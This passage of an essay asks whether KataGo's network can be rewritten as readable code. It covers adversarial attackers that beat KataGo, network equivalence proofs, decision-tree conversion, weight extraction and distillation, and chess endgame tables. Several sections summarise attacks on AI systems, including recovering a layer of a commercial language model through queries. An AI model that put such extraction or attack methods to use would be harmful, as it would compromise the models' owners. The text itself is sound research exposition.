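The nine rounds of attack and defence are the closest parallel to a growing test set. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final program could beat all eight earlier attackers, but the ninth still won 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 playouts. The separately trained attacker in the table, which took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81 per cent at 512 playouts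 but only 4 per cent with more search, at 4,096 playouts.

All the attackers from the nine rounds used rings, varying the ring's size, its location and the stones inside it. People found these variations about equally easy to handle, but the networks did not. A tester who checked B against A on eight kinds of ring would therefore have little reason to expect them to agree on a ninth.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network's design might be responsible. Its filters combine each point with its neighbours, so the network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea with a transformer, which can combine information from distant points directly. With enough search, their program reached roughly the level of top human players, but it had the same weakness. They suspect the cause is self-play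 training, in which a program plays only opponents that share its mistakes.

A mixed design may do better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated ordinary blocks with transformer blocks and reported that the attack's success rate fell from 70 to 24 per cent. They used 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, so the result doesn't measure how the new network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

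KataGo has also changed since these attacks. According to its *Extra Networks* page, training to fix blind spots continued through 2025. KataGo added a stronger network in March 2026 and another, larger one in April. The attacks on older networks can't show how vulnerable the current ones are, or whether a rewrite of a current network matches it.

A more suitable test would train an opponent to find disagreements between A and B. The opponent would play against A and earn a reward for reaching positions where B would move differently. This would train it to find disagreements directly, which matters because A and B can lose to the same attacker for different reasons. The training could take a lot of computation. One of the successful attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained needed about 500 days on a single graphics processor before it was winning regularly at 256 playouts. If the search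 failed, the tester would know only that this opponent, with this much training, had found no disagreement.

### Proofs about programs in general

A proof could rule out disagreements that no opponent has found, but no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output. Suppose program A answers 0 to every whole number *n*. Program B runs a third program for *n* steps, then answers 1 if that program has finished and 0 if it hasn't. A and B always agree if and only if the third program runs forever. A procedure that could compare every pair of programs could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

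This result doesn't apply to Go programs with a fixed search budget, because they always finish and the game has a finite number of positions. In principle, a tester could compare two such programs' moves in every position. The often-quoted figure of 10^172 positions includes illegal ones, because it is the number of ways to make each of the board's 361 points black, white or empty. John Tromp, a computer scientist, calculated that about 2.1 × 10^170 are legal. Checking those at a billion positions a second would take about 10^161 seconds, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. A full comparison would take even longer, because KataGo's choice can also depend on earlier moves.

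A tester could compare two programs on every arrangement of a 4 by 4 board, since there are only about 43 million. But a board that small has no room for the large rings that caused KataGo's trouble. The transformer program misjudged ring positions on an 11 by 11 board, which has about 5 × 10^57 arrangements, too many to check.

A proof doesn't always have to go through the cases one by one. In the counters game, suppose one program divides the pile by four and takes the remainder, while another keeps subtracting four until fewer than four are left and takes that many. They agree for piles of any size because subtracting four never changes the remainder. This proof is short because both methods are easy to understand. When one of the policies is a trained network, the tester has the network's numbers but doesn't know what method they carry out.

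### Comparing two networks

Researchers have developed automatic tools for comparing networks without understanding them. These tools use one of two main definitions of equivalence. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) uses ε-equivalence, which requires the outputs of networks *f* and *g* to stay within a distance ε of each other for every input *x* in a stated region *X*:

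$$\|f(x) - g(x)\|_p < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

The subscript *p* sets how to measure the distance. One common choice is the largest difference in any single output. Top-1 equivalence requires only that both networks give the highest score to the same answer on every input. *CEG4N* (2022) uses it to compare a network with a version that has rounded weights. Two raw go networks that always play their highest-rated move are top-1 equivalent when they play the same move in every position.

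Two policies can choose the same moves without having nearly equal outputs, and the reverse is also possible. Doubling all of a network's scores leaves its choices unchanged but may move the scores far from their original values, while a tiny change in the scores can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied moves. Neither kind of match guarantees the same play when the policy is used with search. Only exactly equal outputs guarantee the same search, provided the rest of the program and any random numbers are also the same.

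Both kinds of check become hard for the same reason. Many networks use a function called a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we knew which ReLUs gave zero, the rest of the network would be a linear formula. But a network with *k* ReLUs can have up to 2^*k* patterns of zeros, and the tester may have to consider a different formula for each.

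For networks of this type, finding an input that breaks ε-equivalence is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running both networks on it, but every known method that is sure to find one if it exists can take exponential time in the worst case. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that finding a counterexample to top-1 equivalence is also NP-complete. Proving that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete.

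The proof for ε-equivalence starts from the problem of deciding whether a single network can produce an output that meets certain conditions, which was already known to be NP-complete. The proof constructs a second network from the first one and an encoding of the conditions, so that the two differ by at least ε only when an input meets those conditions. A fast way of comparing networks would then solve the older problem too. The top-1 proof uses a similar construction.

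These results describe the worst case. A particular pair of networks may be much easier to compare, especially if one is a lightly rounded version of the other, but size is still a serious obstacle. A standard test case for network-checking tools is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. KataGo's largest network in 2019 had forty filtering layers in its main blocks, each with 256 filters, and each filter produced a grid of 361 values. With one ReLU per value, it would have about 3.7 million ReLUs, more than 12,000 times as many.

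Go adds a complication because its inputs are discrete. A tool that checks a continuous region also covers inputs such as half a stone, where two networks may differ even if they agree on every real position. Restricting the check to real positions avoids these false alarms, but the tool must then handle a huge number of separate points.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

A tester who knows something about how a network works may be able to prove more. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers are right on at least a certain share of inputs.

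The obvious proof is to run the network on every input. If each input is four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes 64^4 runs, or about 16.8 million. If a researcher finds that the network gives most weight to the largest number in one step and copies it to the output in another, they can write a verifier, a program that checks the weighting for pairs of numbers and the copying for single numbers. There are only 4,096 ordered pairs. The verifier combines these results, assuming the worst about anything it hasn't checked, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

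*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to test any account of a network's inner workings. The verifier receives the weights and the explanation, and the resulting guarantee is judged by how close it is to the network's real accuracy and how little computation it takes to establish. A mistaken explanation can make the guarantee useless but can't make it false. This test is stricter than interchange interventions, which can succeed on every swap a researcher tries and still leave other inputs unchecked.

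The method also applies to rewriting, because "Return the largest number" is itself a readable program. A guarantee that the network gives the right answer on 95 per cent of inputs is therefore also a guarantee that it matches that program on 95 per cent of inputs. In go, the verifier would have to compare the network's moves with the readable program's instead of with right answers, and would then prove a minimum fidelity over *D*. Unlike an estimate from a sample, that minimum could not be wrong because of an unlucky draw. But an average over ordinary positions would still be little evidence of how well the two match on rings. To cover those, the proof would have to hold for every position that an opponent could bring about.

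Gross and colleagues found early evidence that understanding a network better leads to shorter proofs, and that explanations closer to the network's real workings give better guarantees. Their networks had a single layer and lacked components that most transformers have. Even for these networks, they could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about how the network turns the selected number into an output.

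The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation usually leaves small irregularities in the weights unexplained, and the proof has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer. If there are 100 irregularities and each can shift a score by 0.01, together they could shift it by 1. If their directions were random, the typical shift would be only about 0.1. A network whose correct answer leads by 0.5 would then almost always be right, but the proof would fail because it has to allow for a shift of 1. In a network with several layers, the worst-case allowance from one layer feeds into the next. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement by estimating what the irregularities typically do. That might make larger networks manageable, but it wouldn't rule out the unusual cases that a hostile opponent looks for.

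## What counts as copying the weights?

Filan's ban on "copying over all the numbers" needs a definition of copying, because checking whether a new program contains KataGo's weights is not enough. A short script can turn a network into ordinary-looking code, or replace nearly every number in it, without changing its moves. People can also work out some networks' weights without opening the file that stores them.

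### Turning a network into if-then code

Suppose a tiny network decides whether a go player should attack an enemy group. Its inputs are *a*, the number of empty points next to the player's own group, and *b*, the same count for the enemy group. Between input and output are two hidden units. Each calculates a weighted sum and applies a ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - 2), \qquad \text{score} = 3h_1 - 2h_2 - 1$$

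The player attacks if the score is positive.

A unit is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the ReLUs disappear and the score becomes a single formula. With both units on, it is 3(*a* − *b* + 1) − 2(*b* − 2) − 1, or 3*a* − 5*b* + 6. Working out the other three cases gives a program that always returns the same score as the network:

```
if a - b + 1 > 0:
    if b - 2 > 0:  score = 3*a - 5*b + 6
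    else:          score = 3*a - 3*b + 2
else:
    if b - 2 > 0:  score = 3 - 2*b
    else:          score = -1
```

For example, if *a* is 4 and *b* is 3, the hidden units give 2 and 1, so the network's score is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. The program uses its top formula and gets 12 − 15 + 6, which is also 3. The constants 5 and 6 in that formula don't appear in the network.

This kind of program is an oblique decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions that can each combine several inputs. *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks* (Orfanos, 2023) proved that the conversion works for ReLU networks with any number of layers, provided that each unit receives every output of the previous layer. A unit in the second layer adds up outputs from the first. Earlier questions in the tree have already determined which first-layer units are on, so the translator can write the second-layer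 unit's sum directly in terms of *a* and *b*. The same step works for every later layer. To choose among go's 362 moves, counting the pass, the tree would need another 361 questions on each path to find the highest score.

Each hidden unit adds a question to every path, so *n* units give up to 2^*n* paths. Ten units give up to 1,024 and 32 give up to about 4.3 billion. For a network with 3.7 million ReLUs, roughly the number in KataGo's largest 2019 network, the maximum has more than a million digits. Many of these paths would be impossible. If a third unit switched on when *b* was above 5, no position could turn it on and leave *h*₂ off. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) describes a similar conversion that removes such paths. Even so, a tree for go might need a separate path for almost every position.

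Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, made their trees smaller by keeping only the paths that the network used. They trained 32-unit networks on eight control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk. Over 100 runs of a task, the networks used between about 200 and 5,000 of the 4.3 billion possible paths. The shortened programs did well on every task but one. However, they match the network exactly only in the situations that came up, so they have the same limitation as a fidelity test on visited positions.

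A translator can avoid the growth by giving each unit its own if-statement, which keeps the sum if it is positive and otherwise uses zero. Both branches then continue to the next unit, so the paths rejoin. The resulting program is about as long as the list of weights and no easier to understand, so requiring "ordinary code" rules out almost nothing.

### The same function with different numbers

The tiny network would give the same scores if *h*₁ and *h*₂ swapped places. It would also give the same scores if someone multiplied everything going into *h*₁ by ten and divided its outgoing weight by ten, so that the unit became ReLU(10*a* − 10*b* + 10) and its outgoing weight became 0.3. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains, this works because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number *c* multiplies its output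 by *c* as well:

$$v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + d) = \frac{v}{c} \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w \cdot x + c\,d)$$

Here *x* is the input, *w* and *d* are the unit's incoming weights and constant, and *v* is its outgoing weight.

Every hidden unit can have its own value of *c*, and if each *c* is a power of two, the change normally causes no new rounding errors. The 256 grids between the two filters of an ordinary KataGo block can also go in any of 256! orders, a number with 507 digits. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only the highest-rated move matters, one can also multiply all the final scores by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each. A script could therefore change every non-zero number in the file without changing any move.

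A tester could undo reordering and rescaling by putting the units in a standard order and scaling them to a standard size. This would still miss some copies, because some networks have further symmetries. For example, if one unit is always off when another is on, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect the output. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways extra symmetries can arise, and says that nobody knows in general which networks have them.

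### Working out weights from answers

Suppose someone can't open the tiny network's file but can ask for its score on any values of *a* and *b*, including fractions. With *b* at 2, the score stays at −1 until *a* reaches 1, then rises by 3 for each further point. With *b* at 3, the bend is at *a* = 2. The bends therefore lie on the line *a* − *b* + 1 = 0, which gives the weights into *h*₁ up to a scale factor. The change in slope gives the outgoing weight on the same scale.

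*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) developed this idea into a general method. In deeper layers, the boundary where a unit switches on bends as it crosses the boundary of an earlier unit, and the weight between them can be calculated from the size of the bend. Rolnick and Körding proved that, under certain conditions, the method recovers a network's structure and weights up to reordering and rescaling. In tests on small networks, they accurately recovered the first layer of those with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of those with two. The method fails if noise is added to the network's answers.

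Cryptographers have taken this further. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), a 2020 attack by Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov needed a manageable number of queries but exponential time to find the signs of the weights. Later researchers eliminated the need for exponential time, and in 2026 some extended the attacks to convolutional networks, which use filters, as KataGo's network does. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one whole layer from each of two commercial OpenAI language models for less than $20, again up to symmetries.

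Recovering KataGo's weights from its games would be much harder, because an opponent sees only the chosen move, without any scores. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that when an attacker sees only the final choice, a single unit that is almost always on can block the attack. Finding an input that switches such a unit off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The attacks also rely on changing the input by tiny amounts, which go positions don't allow.

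A rule against opening the weights file doesn't cover every way of getting the weights, since a person could obtain them by querying the network. But matching the network's answers doesn't prove that anyone has recovered its weights. In some experiments, Biswas and colleagues rebuilt small networks that agreed with the originals on between 98.9 and 99.9 per cent of 5,000 new inputs. They used privileged information from inside the originals, and they warn that even this level of agreement doesn't identify the weights.

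### Training a new network on the old one's answers

Distillation copies behaviour without recovering any weights. A trainer collects an existing model's answers to many inputs and adjusts a new model until it gives similar ones. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes distilling commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. The new models started from BERT, a public language model, and learned to mimic the commercial ones accurately and cheaply. One of them learned from both an OpenAI model and a Cohere model, so it is hard to say which company's weights it would have copied.

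A go network distilled from KataGo would satisfy Filan's wording because its weights would be new. It might also inherit KataGo's mistakes, including its misjudgement of rings, if the training positions elicited them. But its maker would understand no better how KataGo chooses moves, and would still have to run one of the two networks to find out how KataGo responds to a mimicking opponent.

### What a clean-room rewrite would need

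Software companies faced a similar question long before neural networks became common. Copyright protects a program's code but not what the program does, so a rival may write its own program that does the same thing. To show that it copied nothing, the rival can use a clean-room process. One team studies the original and writes a specification of its behaviour. Programmers who have never seen the original code write a new program from that specification. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies used this process to write its own version of the built-in software that starts an IBM PC.

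A useful clean-room specification of KataGo's network would have to explain its play in terms a programmer could act on, such as when KataGo treats a group as safe. Writing that explanation is the hard part of Filan's challenge. If the specification listed the sums the network calculates, the programmers would be copying the weights indirectly. If it listed KataGo's moves in millions of positions, they would have little choice but to train a network on the list, which is distillation.

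A clean-room specification may contain numbers from the original. For example, programs on an IBM PC request services from the built-in software by number, so a replacement has to use the same numbers. The programmers writing the replacement know why they need those numbers, but nobody can yet explain most of KataGo's weights in a similar way.

### Someone who memorises every weight

The clean-room process keeps the programmers away from the original code because people can remember code they have seen. *An Analogy for Interpretability*, an online essay, describes an extreme case in which someone memorises all the weights of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The author's intuition is that this person could not claim to have interpreted the model.

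A person who memorized one number a second without sleeping would need nine months to learn the roughly 24 million weights in KataGo's main filters. They could then write out the program without looking at the file, but it would still be a copy. They could also predict KataGo's moves in principle. On a full-size board, however, those filters perform about 8.5 billion multiplications to evaluate one position, which would take the person 270 years at one a second. A commenter on Filan's post objected that somebody who knows a network only in this way has to simulate it to use the knowledge, and so is just consulting the network.

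The essay also describes the opposite problem, using a very short program that can play any finite game perfectly, given an enormous computer, by working through every continuation. Anyone can understand the method, but following why it wins a particular game of chess might mean holding a vast tree of moves in mind. The essay suggests that people feel they fully understand something when they know both the rule and the examples and can see how they connect. Someone who had memorised KataGo's weights would not know the rule, and would need centuries of arithmetic to work out the examples.

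### Testing four rules

The table applies four possible definitions of the ban to six programs that someone might submit. "Allowed" means only that the program doesn't break the ban under that definition.

| Submitted program | No number that appears in the network | No training | Much shorter than the weights | A reason for every constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered and rescaled network | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
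| Exact decision tree | Allowed after rescaling | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Network distilled from KataGo | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed if small | Excluded |
| Weights typed from memory | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Program that repeats KataGo's training | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded if it covers generated numbers |
| Hand-written program with explained constants | Excluded if a number matches by chance | Allowed | Allowed if short | Allowed |

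A rule that the program may contain **no number from the network** is the closest to Filan's wording, but it is easy to evade and can also exclude programs that copied nothing. KataGo's network has 24 million weights, so it probably contains a match for almost any small constant, at least to three decimal places. A broader rule could forbid any number calculated from the weights, which would exclude both rescaling and the decision tree. But if a researcher discovered by reading the weights that a unit switches on when a group has fewer than two empty points next to it, the broader rule would forbid using that "two" in a program, even though finding it was real progress.

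The broader rule would also exclude some programs that are easy to read. Orfanos and Lelis converted a small network for driving a simulated car out of a valley into a program with a single if-then statement. Its numbers come from the network, but a person can follow the whole program.

**No training.** A commenter on Filan's post proposed that neither the program nor its author should do any training, "or equivalent", during the work. This excludes distillation but allows the decision tree, because translating a network doesn't require training. It is also unclear what would count as training for the author. A strong go player's judgement comes from years of practice, and a player who studied KataGo's games until they could guess its moves would be a little like a distilled network. Read strictly, the rule would even forbid automatically adjusting ten readable constants.

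Another commenter tried to list the methods that a fair test should forbid, including running a second copy of the program and memorising its code and tracing through it by hand. The list seemed to lead to a ban on all automation, since any automatic system that predicts the moves accurately is effectively a go program. Filan admitted that his condition, that people write the program themselves and don't just copy the original, was slightly ambiguous, but he didn't expect it to cause much trouble in practice.

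One possible rule requires the program to be much shorter than the weights, measured by description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. This excludes the rescaled network, the full tree and the memorised weights, regardless of where their numbers came from. But a short program can still be opaque. A small distilled network might pass, and so might KataGo's training program, which is far shorter than the weights it produces. The rule would also exclude the gigantic but understandable program that Paul Christiano was willing to accept.

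**A reason for every constant.** Under this rule, the author must explain each number's value without simply pointing to the network. Someone who changes the number should then be able to predict what will go wrong. This rule fits Filan's purpose best. Like a clean-room specification, it can allow a number that also appears in KataGo, but the author must be able to justify it. The rule has to cover numbers that the program generates when it runs. Otherwise, KataGo's training program could pass if the author explained its settings but not the resulting weights.

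The symmetries limit what an author can be asked to explain. There is no go-related reason why the outgoing weight of *h*₁ is 3 rather than 0.3, because rescaling can change one into the other. An explanation has to be about something that rescaling doesn't change, such as where the unit switches on or how much the score changes when it does.

Deciding what counts as a reason is also hard. "This value predicts the winner best" is true of many fitted numbers, so accepting it as a reason would allow most of what training produces. But rejecting it would exclude some ordinary engineering, such as the 1.1 in KataGo's search formula, which the rules of go don't require. A sensible compromise would allow a few fitted constants if the author explains what each one measures and reports how many there are.

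The rule's effect also depends on the criterion for "the same policy". If the program has to reproduce KataGo's mistakes, it needs reasons that concern KataGo and its training, since a bad move can't be justified as good play. If it has to match every move, Hobson's point about random seeds applies, and some of its constants may have no reason behind them.

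## In what sense is a chess endgame table readable?

An endgame table lists the result of perfect play for every chess position with a given set of pieces. Unlike a network's weights, each result follows from the rules of the game. Anyone can look up a position and understand the answer, but the largest complete public set covers more than 400 trillion positions, far more than anyone could read.

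### How a program builds a table

A chess player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king when it has no legal escape. The simplest tables cover three pieces, such as a white king and queen against a black king. To build the table for these pieces, a program first lists every legal position, both with White to move and with Black to move. Without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the result, so the program can restrict the black king to ten of the 64 squares. The white king then has at most 60 squares and the queen 62, which gives at most 37,200 arrangements of the pieces.

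The program then finds the checkmates and works backwards from them:

```
mark each checkmate as LOST in 0
for n = 1, 2, 3, ... until a round marks nothing:
    for each unmarked position:
        if some move leads to a position LOST in n - 1:
            mark it WON in n
        if it has legal moves, and all of them lead to
        positions that were WON before this round:
            mark it LOST in n
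mark everything left over as DRAWN
```

Here *n* counts half-moves (one player's turn each), and WON and LOST refer to the player whose turn it is. That player wins if at least one move wins, and loses only if every move loses.

Chess players name squares by column (a to h) and row (1 to 8). Suppose the black king is on c8, at the edge of the board, the white king is on c6, the white queen is on h7 and Black has to move. The white king guards the three squares in front of the black king, so the black king can go only to b8 or d8. The queen then gives checkmate, on b7 if the king went to b8 or on d7 if it went to d8.

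The program works through these positions in reverse order. It marks the two checkmates as LOST in 0, then marks the positions where White is about to deliver them as WON in 1. Both of Black's moves from c8 lead to those positions, so the position with the black king on c8 is LOST in 2. If the white king starts on c5 instead and it is White's turn, moving it to c6 leaves Black in that lost position, so the starting position is WON in 3.

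Some positions remain unmarked. If the black king is on a8, the queen is on b6, the white king is far away and it is Black's turn, Black is not in check but has no legal move. This is stalemate, a draw. Black can also draw by capturing an undefended queen. From every other position, White can force checkmate within ten moves.

Tables for smaller endgames must be built before tables for larger ones, because a capture reduces the number of pieces and a pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, usually a queen. When a table is complete, a separate program checks each position's value against the values of the positions one move away. In the example, a position marked WON in 3 must have a move to a position marked LOST in 2.

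### What the entries hold

The most basic entry records whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss. Knowing the result isn't always enough to win a game, because a player who chooses any winning move might move a piece back and forth forever. Most tables therefore also store a distance. Distance to mate is the number of moves until checkmate if the winner plays as quickly as possible and the loser holds out as long as possible.

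Another common measure, distance to zeroing, comes from the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw if both sides have made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. A capture or pawn move resets the count to zero, so this measure gives the number of moves until the winner can make one that keeps the win. A table that takes the rule into account can also label positions that are wins without the rule but draws under it.

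Distance to zeroing and distance to mate can rank moves differently. In one textbook position, White can capture a rook immediately and give checkmate on the third move, or ignore the rook and give checkmate on the second. Both choices win, but the capture ranks higher by distance to zeroing and lower by distance to mate.

When the best result is a draw, a table usually rates all the drawing moves equally, even if one of them is much harder for a human opponent to answer. The table therefore needs an extra rule for choosing between equal moves to define a single policy.

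The standard public tables are the Syzygy tables, which the programmer Ronald de Man introduced in 2013. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Syzygy Bases*, these tables store results and distances to zeroing in separate files, and the distance files omit one side's values to save space. A program can recover the missing values by looking one move ahead. The sizes below count kings and pawns as pieces.

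| Pieces | Different positions | Size of the Syzygy tables |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 26 KB |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 980 MB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |

The seven-piece figures come from Lichess' *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, which the free chess website published in 2018 when Bojun Guo finished five months of calculation. They work out at

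$$\frac{18.4 \times 10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{4.24 \times 10^{14} \text{ positions}} \approx 0.35 \text{ bits per position}$$

If wins, draws and losses were equally likely and followed no pattern, storing the result would take about 1.6 bits per position. The tables use much less, even though they also store distances, because similar positions often have the same result and the files record such regularities compactly. Researchers at Moscow State University calculated a different seven-piece set in 2012, which stores distance to mate and takes up about 140 TB, or 2.6 bits per position.

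The regularities that help a computer compress the files don't necessarily help a person read them. In the longest seven-piece win, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before the winner makes a decisive capture. Under the fifty-move rule, the losing side could claim a draw long before then.

Eight-piece tables are still incomplete. In 2025, Marc Bourzutschky and the programmer Niklas Fiekas prepared a partial set for Lichess. It covers positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same column. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) dates the public announcement to February 2026 and also reports a win that takes 584 moves. According to Lichess' *Op1*, the files take up 63 TiB. They cover about 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimated that these include about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games.

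### Beyond knowing the algorithm

In Filan's thread, a commenter named interstice raised endgame tables as an objection. Interstice thought a go program's knowledge might include huge weighted sums of board features, and offered the tables as "an even more pointed example". Interstice asked what it could mean to fully understand a table beyond understanding the algorithms that construct it, and whether it was reasonable to try to play endgames as well as the tables do.

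Paul Christiano replied that the answer depends on the goal. One "lazy" version of the goal was his gigantic but locally readable object, and the other was a system that can answer any question about what the model knows. He thought endgame tables were a fairly straightforward case under either version, since they consist of statements such as "position X is a win for white".

Christiano's reply answers interstice's question by dropping the requirement that one person understand everything at once. It does less to show that a go network could meet this weaker requirement, because a table is already a list of statements about chess, while someone would first have to work out how a network's numbers relate to go. The reply shows that a huge object can be locally readable, but not that every huge object has a locally readable equivalent of manageable size.

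Other commenters wanted more from a lazy system than a table provides. Nisan imagined one that could correctly explain any game, move, position or principle as the go program understands it. A table can grade every move in an endgame, but it has no entry for a principle such as "bring the king towards the centre". Adam Shimi pointed out that a person would still need to know what to ask. With a seven-piece table, that means choosing which of the 424 trillion positions to look up.

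A commenter called gjm suggested a standard between a single lookup and complete mastery. For any decision the program makes, some procedure should almost always give an explanation people can understand, and these explanations should fit into a reasonably consistent framework. A table fully meets the second condition because every explanation takes the same form: the move is good because it leads to a position with a certain value, and the position has that value because of the positions after it. Whether people can understand an explanation depends on its length.

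### Reading an entry and reading the whole

These arguments concern two different kinds of readability. An object is locally readable if a person can understand each entry or step when looking it up, and globally readable if a person can grasp the whole well enough to predict it or use it unaided. Endgame tables are clearly locally readable but not globally readable.

Even local readability covers more than one ability, since a person may be able to read an entry but not check it. A person can read the entry "WON in 3" from the king-and-queen example and confirm it in a minute by following one White move, two Black replies and the checkmate after each. The entry for the 1,034-half-move win is just as easy to read, but nobody could check it by hand. The proof needs only one good White move at each turn, but it has to answer every Black reply. If Black had just two replies each time and the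 lines never met again, there would be 2^517 lines, or about 10^155. In fact, different lines often reach the same position, so the number of positions to check can't exceed the size of the table, though that could still be far too many for a person.

The algorithm above, by contrast, fits in ten lines, and a full program would add only the rules of chess and some bookkeeping. De Man published the real generator, so anyone can study it. A person who understood the program would know why every entry has its value, in the sense of knowing how the program calculated it, but could not say whether a particular seven-piece position was won without running the program or using its output.

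Someone who understands the algorithm has a complete explanation of the table but can't use it unaided to play well. Understanding "beyond" the algorithm, in Interstice's sense, would therefore have to come from shortcuts, such as rules that a player could apply without calculating millions of positions. The tables alone don't show whether such rules exist for a given endgame.

### Trying to measure readability

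Readability is hard to measure because it depends on the reader. In Filan's thread, Jacob Pfau distinguished explanations that have to work for learners in general from those tailored to what a particular learner already knows. An endgame specialist may see at a glance why a position is drawn, while a beginner would need to see the moves. Testing with people is the most direct measure, but it is expensive, and the results may not apply to other readers.

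Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tried to evaluate interpretability without human readers. They used Zachary Lipton's 2018 distinction between two kinds of simulatability, which is a person's ability to carry out a model's calculation. One kind concerns how hard it is to work through a single decision, and the other how hard it is to read the entire policy. They used running time and size in bytes as the respective proxies.

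Researchers trained roughly 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks on tasks such as balancing a pole, controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games. The policies were simple formulas, decision trees and tiny networks. Before measuring them, the researchers "unfolded" each one into plain Python that carried out every operation separately. Without this step, policies of the same type scored almost the same even when their parameter counts differed widely, which contradicts studies where people found larger trees harder to understand.

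After unfolding, decision trees were faster than networks because a tree follows only one path for each decision. But small networks could take up less space than trees with a similar number of parameters. The policy that best combined readability and performance was a small network for landing a simulated spacecraft and a tree for the video game Pong. None of the small policies reached the target score in the game Seaquest, which needed 180 numbers to describe each situation.

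The same two measures, with a person doing one step a second, give very different pictures of an endgame table and KataGo's network.

| Object | Working out one move | Reading all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-piece tables | One lookup for each legal move | 13 million years |
| Main filters of KataGo's largest 2019 network | 270 years | Nine months |
| Program that builds the tables | Up to millions of years | Hours or days |

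A step here means reading one entry or number, or doing one multiplication. The last row is a rough guess, but it shows why the treatment of loops matters. The table-building program is short because it repeats a few instructions an enormous number of times. If someone unfolded it completely, as Kohler and colleagues did with their policies, it would lose most of its size advantage. They also acknowledge that when a loop's length depends on the situation, the unfolded program's size changes from one decision to the next.

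Neither measure captures whether a person understands why a move is good. A person can quickly look up a move in a table even when no one could follow the proof that the move is good.

*LINT* (Bashir, 2024) tests whether an explanation contains enough information to reconstruct a program. One language model reads the program and explains it in ordinary English. A second model, given only the explanation, tries to reconstruct the program. A third checks that the explanation isn't just a set of step-by-step coding instructions. The score is how closely the new program's behaviour matches the original's.

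Bashir tried this on standard programming problems and on programs that play MicroRTS, a simple strategy game. To see whether the score reflected readability, she compared normal programs with deliberately obscured versions that behaved the same way. She obscured the MicroRTS programs by adding useless code at two levels of severity. The more obscure versions scored lower. A measure of behaviour alone could not have distinguished them from the originals. Bashir still regards tests with people as the best evidence, and she warns that a language model may have seen a program before or may invent details.

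An endgame table would get full marks on this test, although nobody could use it unaided. A competent programmer with enough computing power could rebuild the entire table from the single sentence "this gives the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces". The score would show that the table has a short, exact description, but a table can have such a description without being easy to grasp as a whole.

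The corresponding sentence for KataGo, "this plays go extremely well", would not be enough to reproduce it, because many different programs fit that description. The explanation would also have to describe where KataGo's play departs from perfection.

### Where a learned player differs from the table

Endgame tables let researchers find those departures exactly, which is impossible in most go positions. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared the tables with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. Like KataGo, it learns through self-play and combines a policy head, a value head and a search.

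They tested every three- and four-piece position in nine endgames where the choice of move could affect the result, leaving out symmetrical duplicates. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The researchers used two versions of the network. The weak one had received only 60 updates since starting from random play, while the strong one was the best in its series up to May 2021. Across all nine endgames, about 20.7 million positions, the total numbers of mistakes were:

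| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations a move |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

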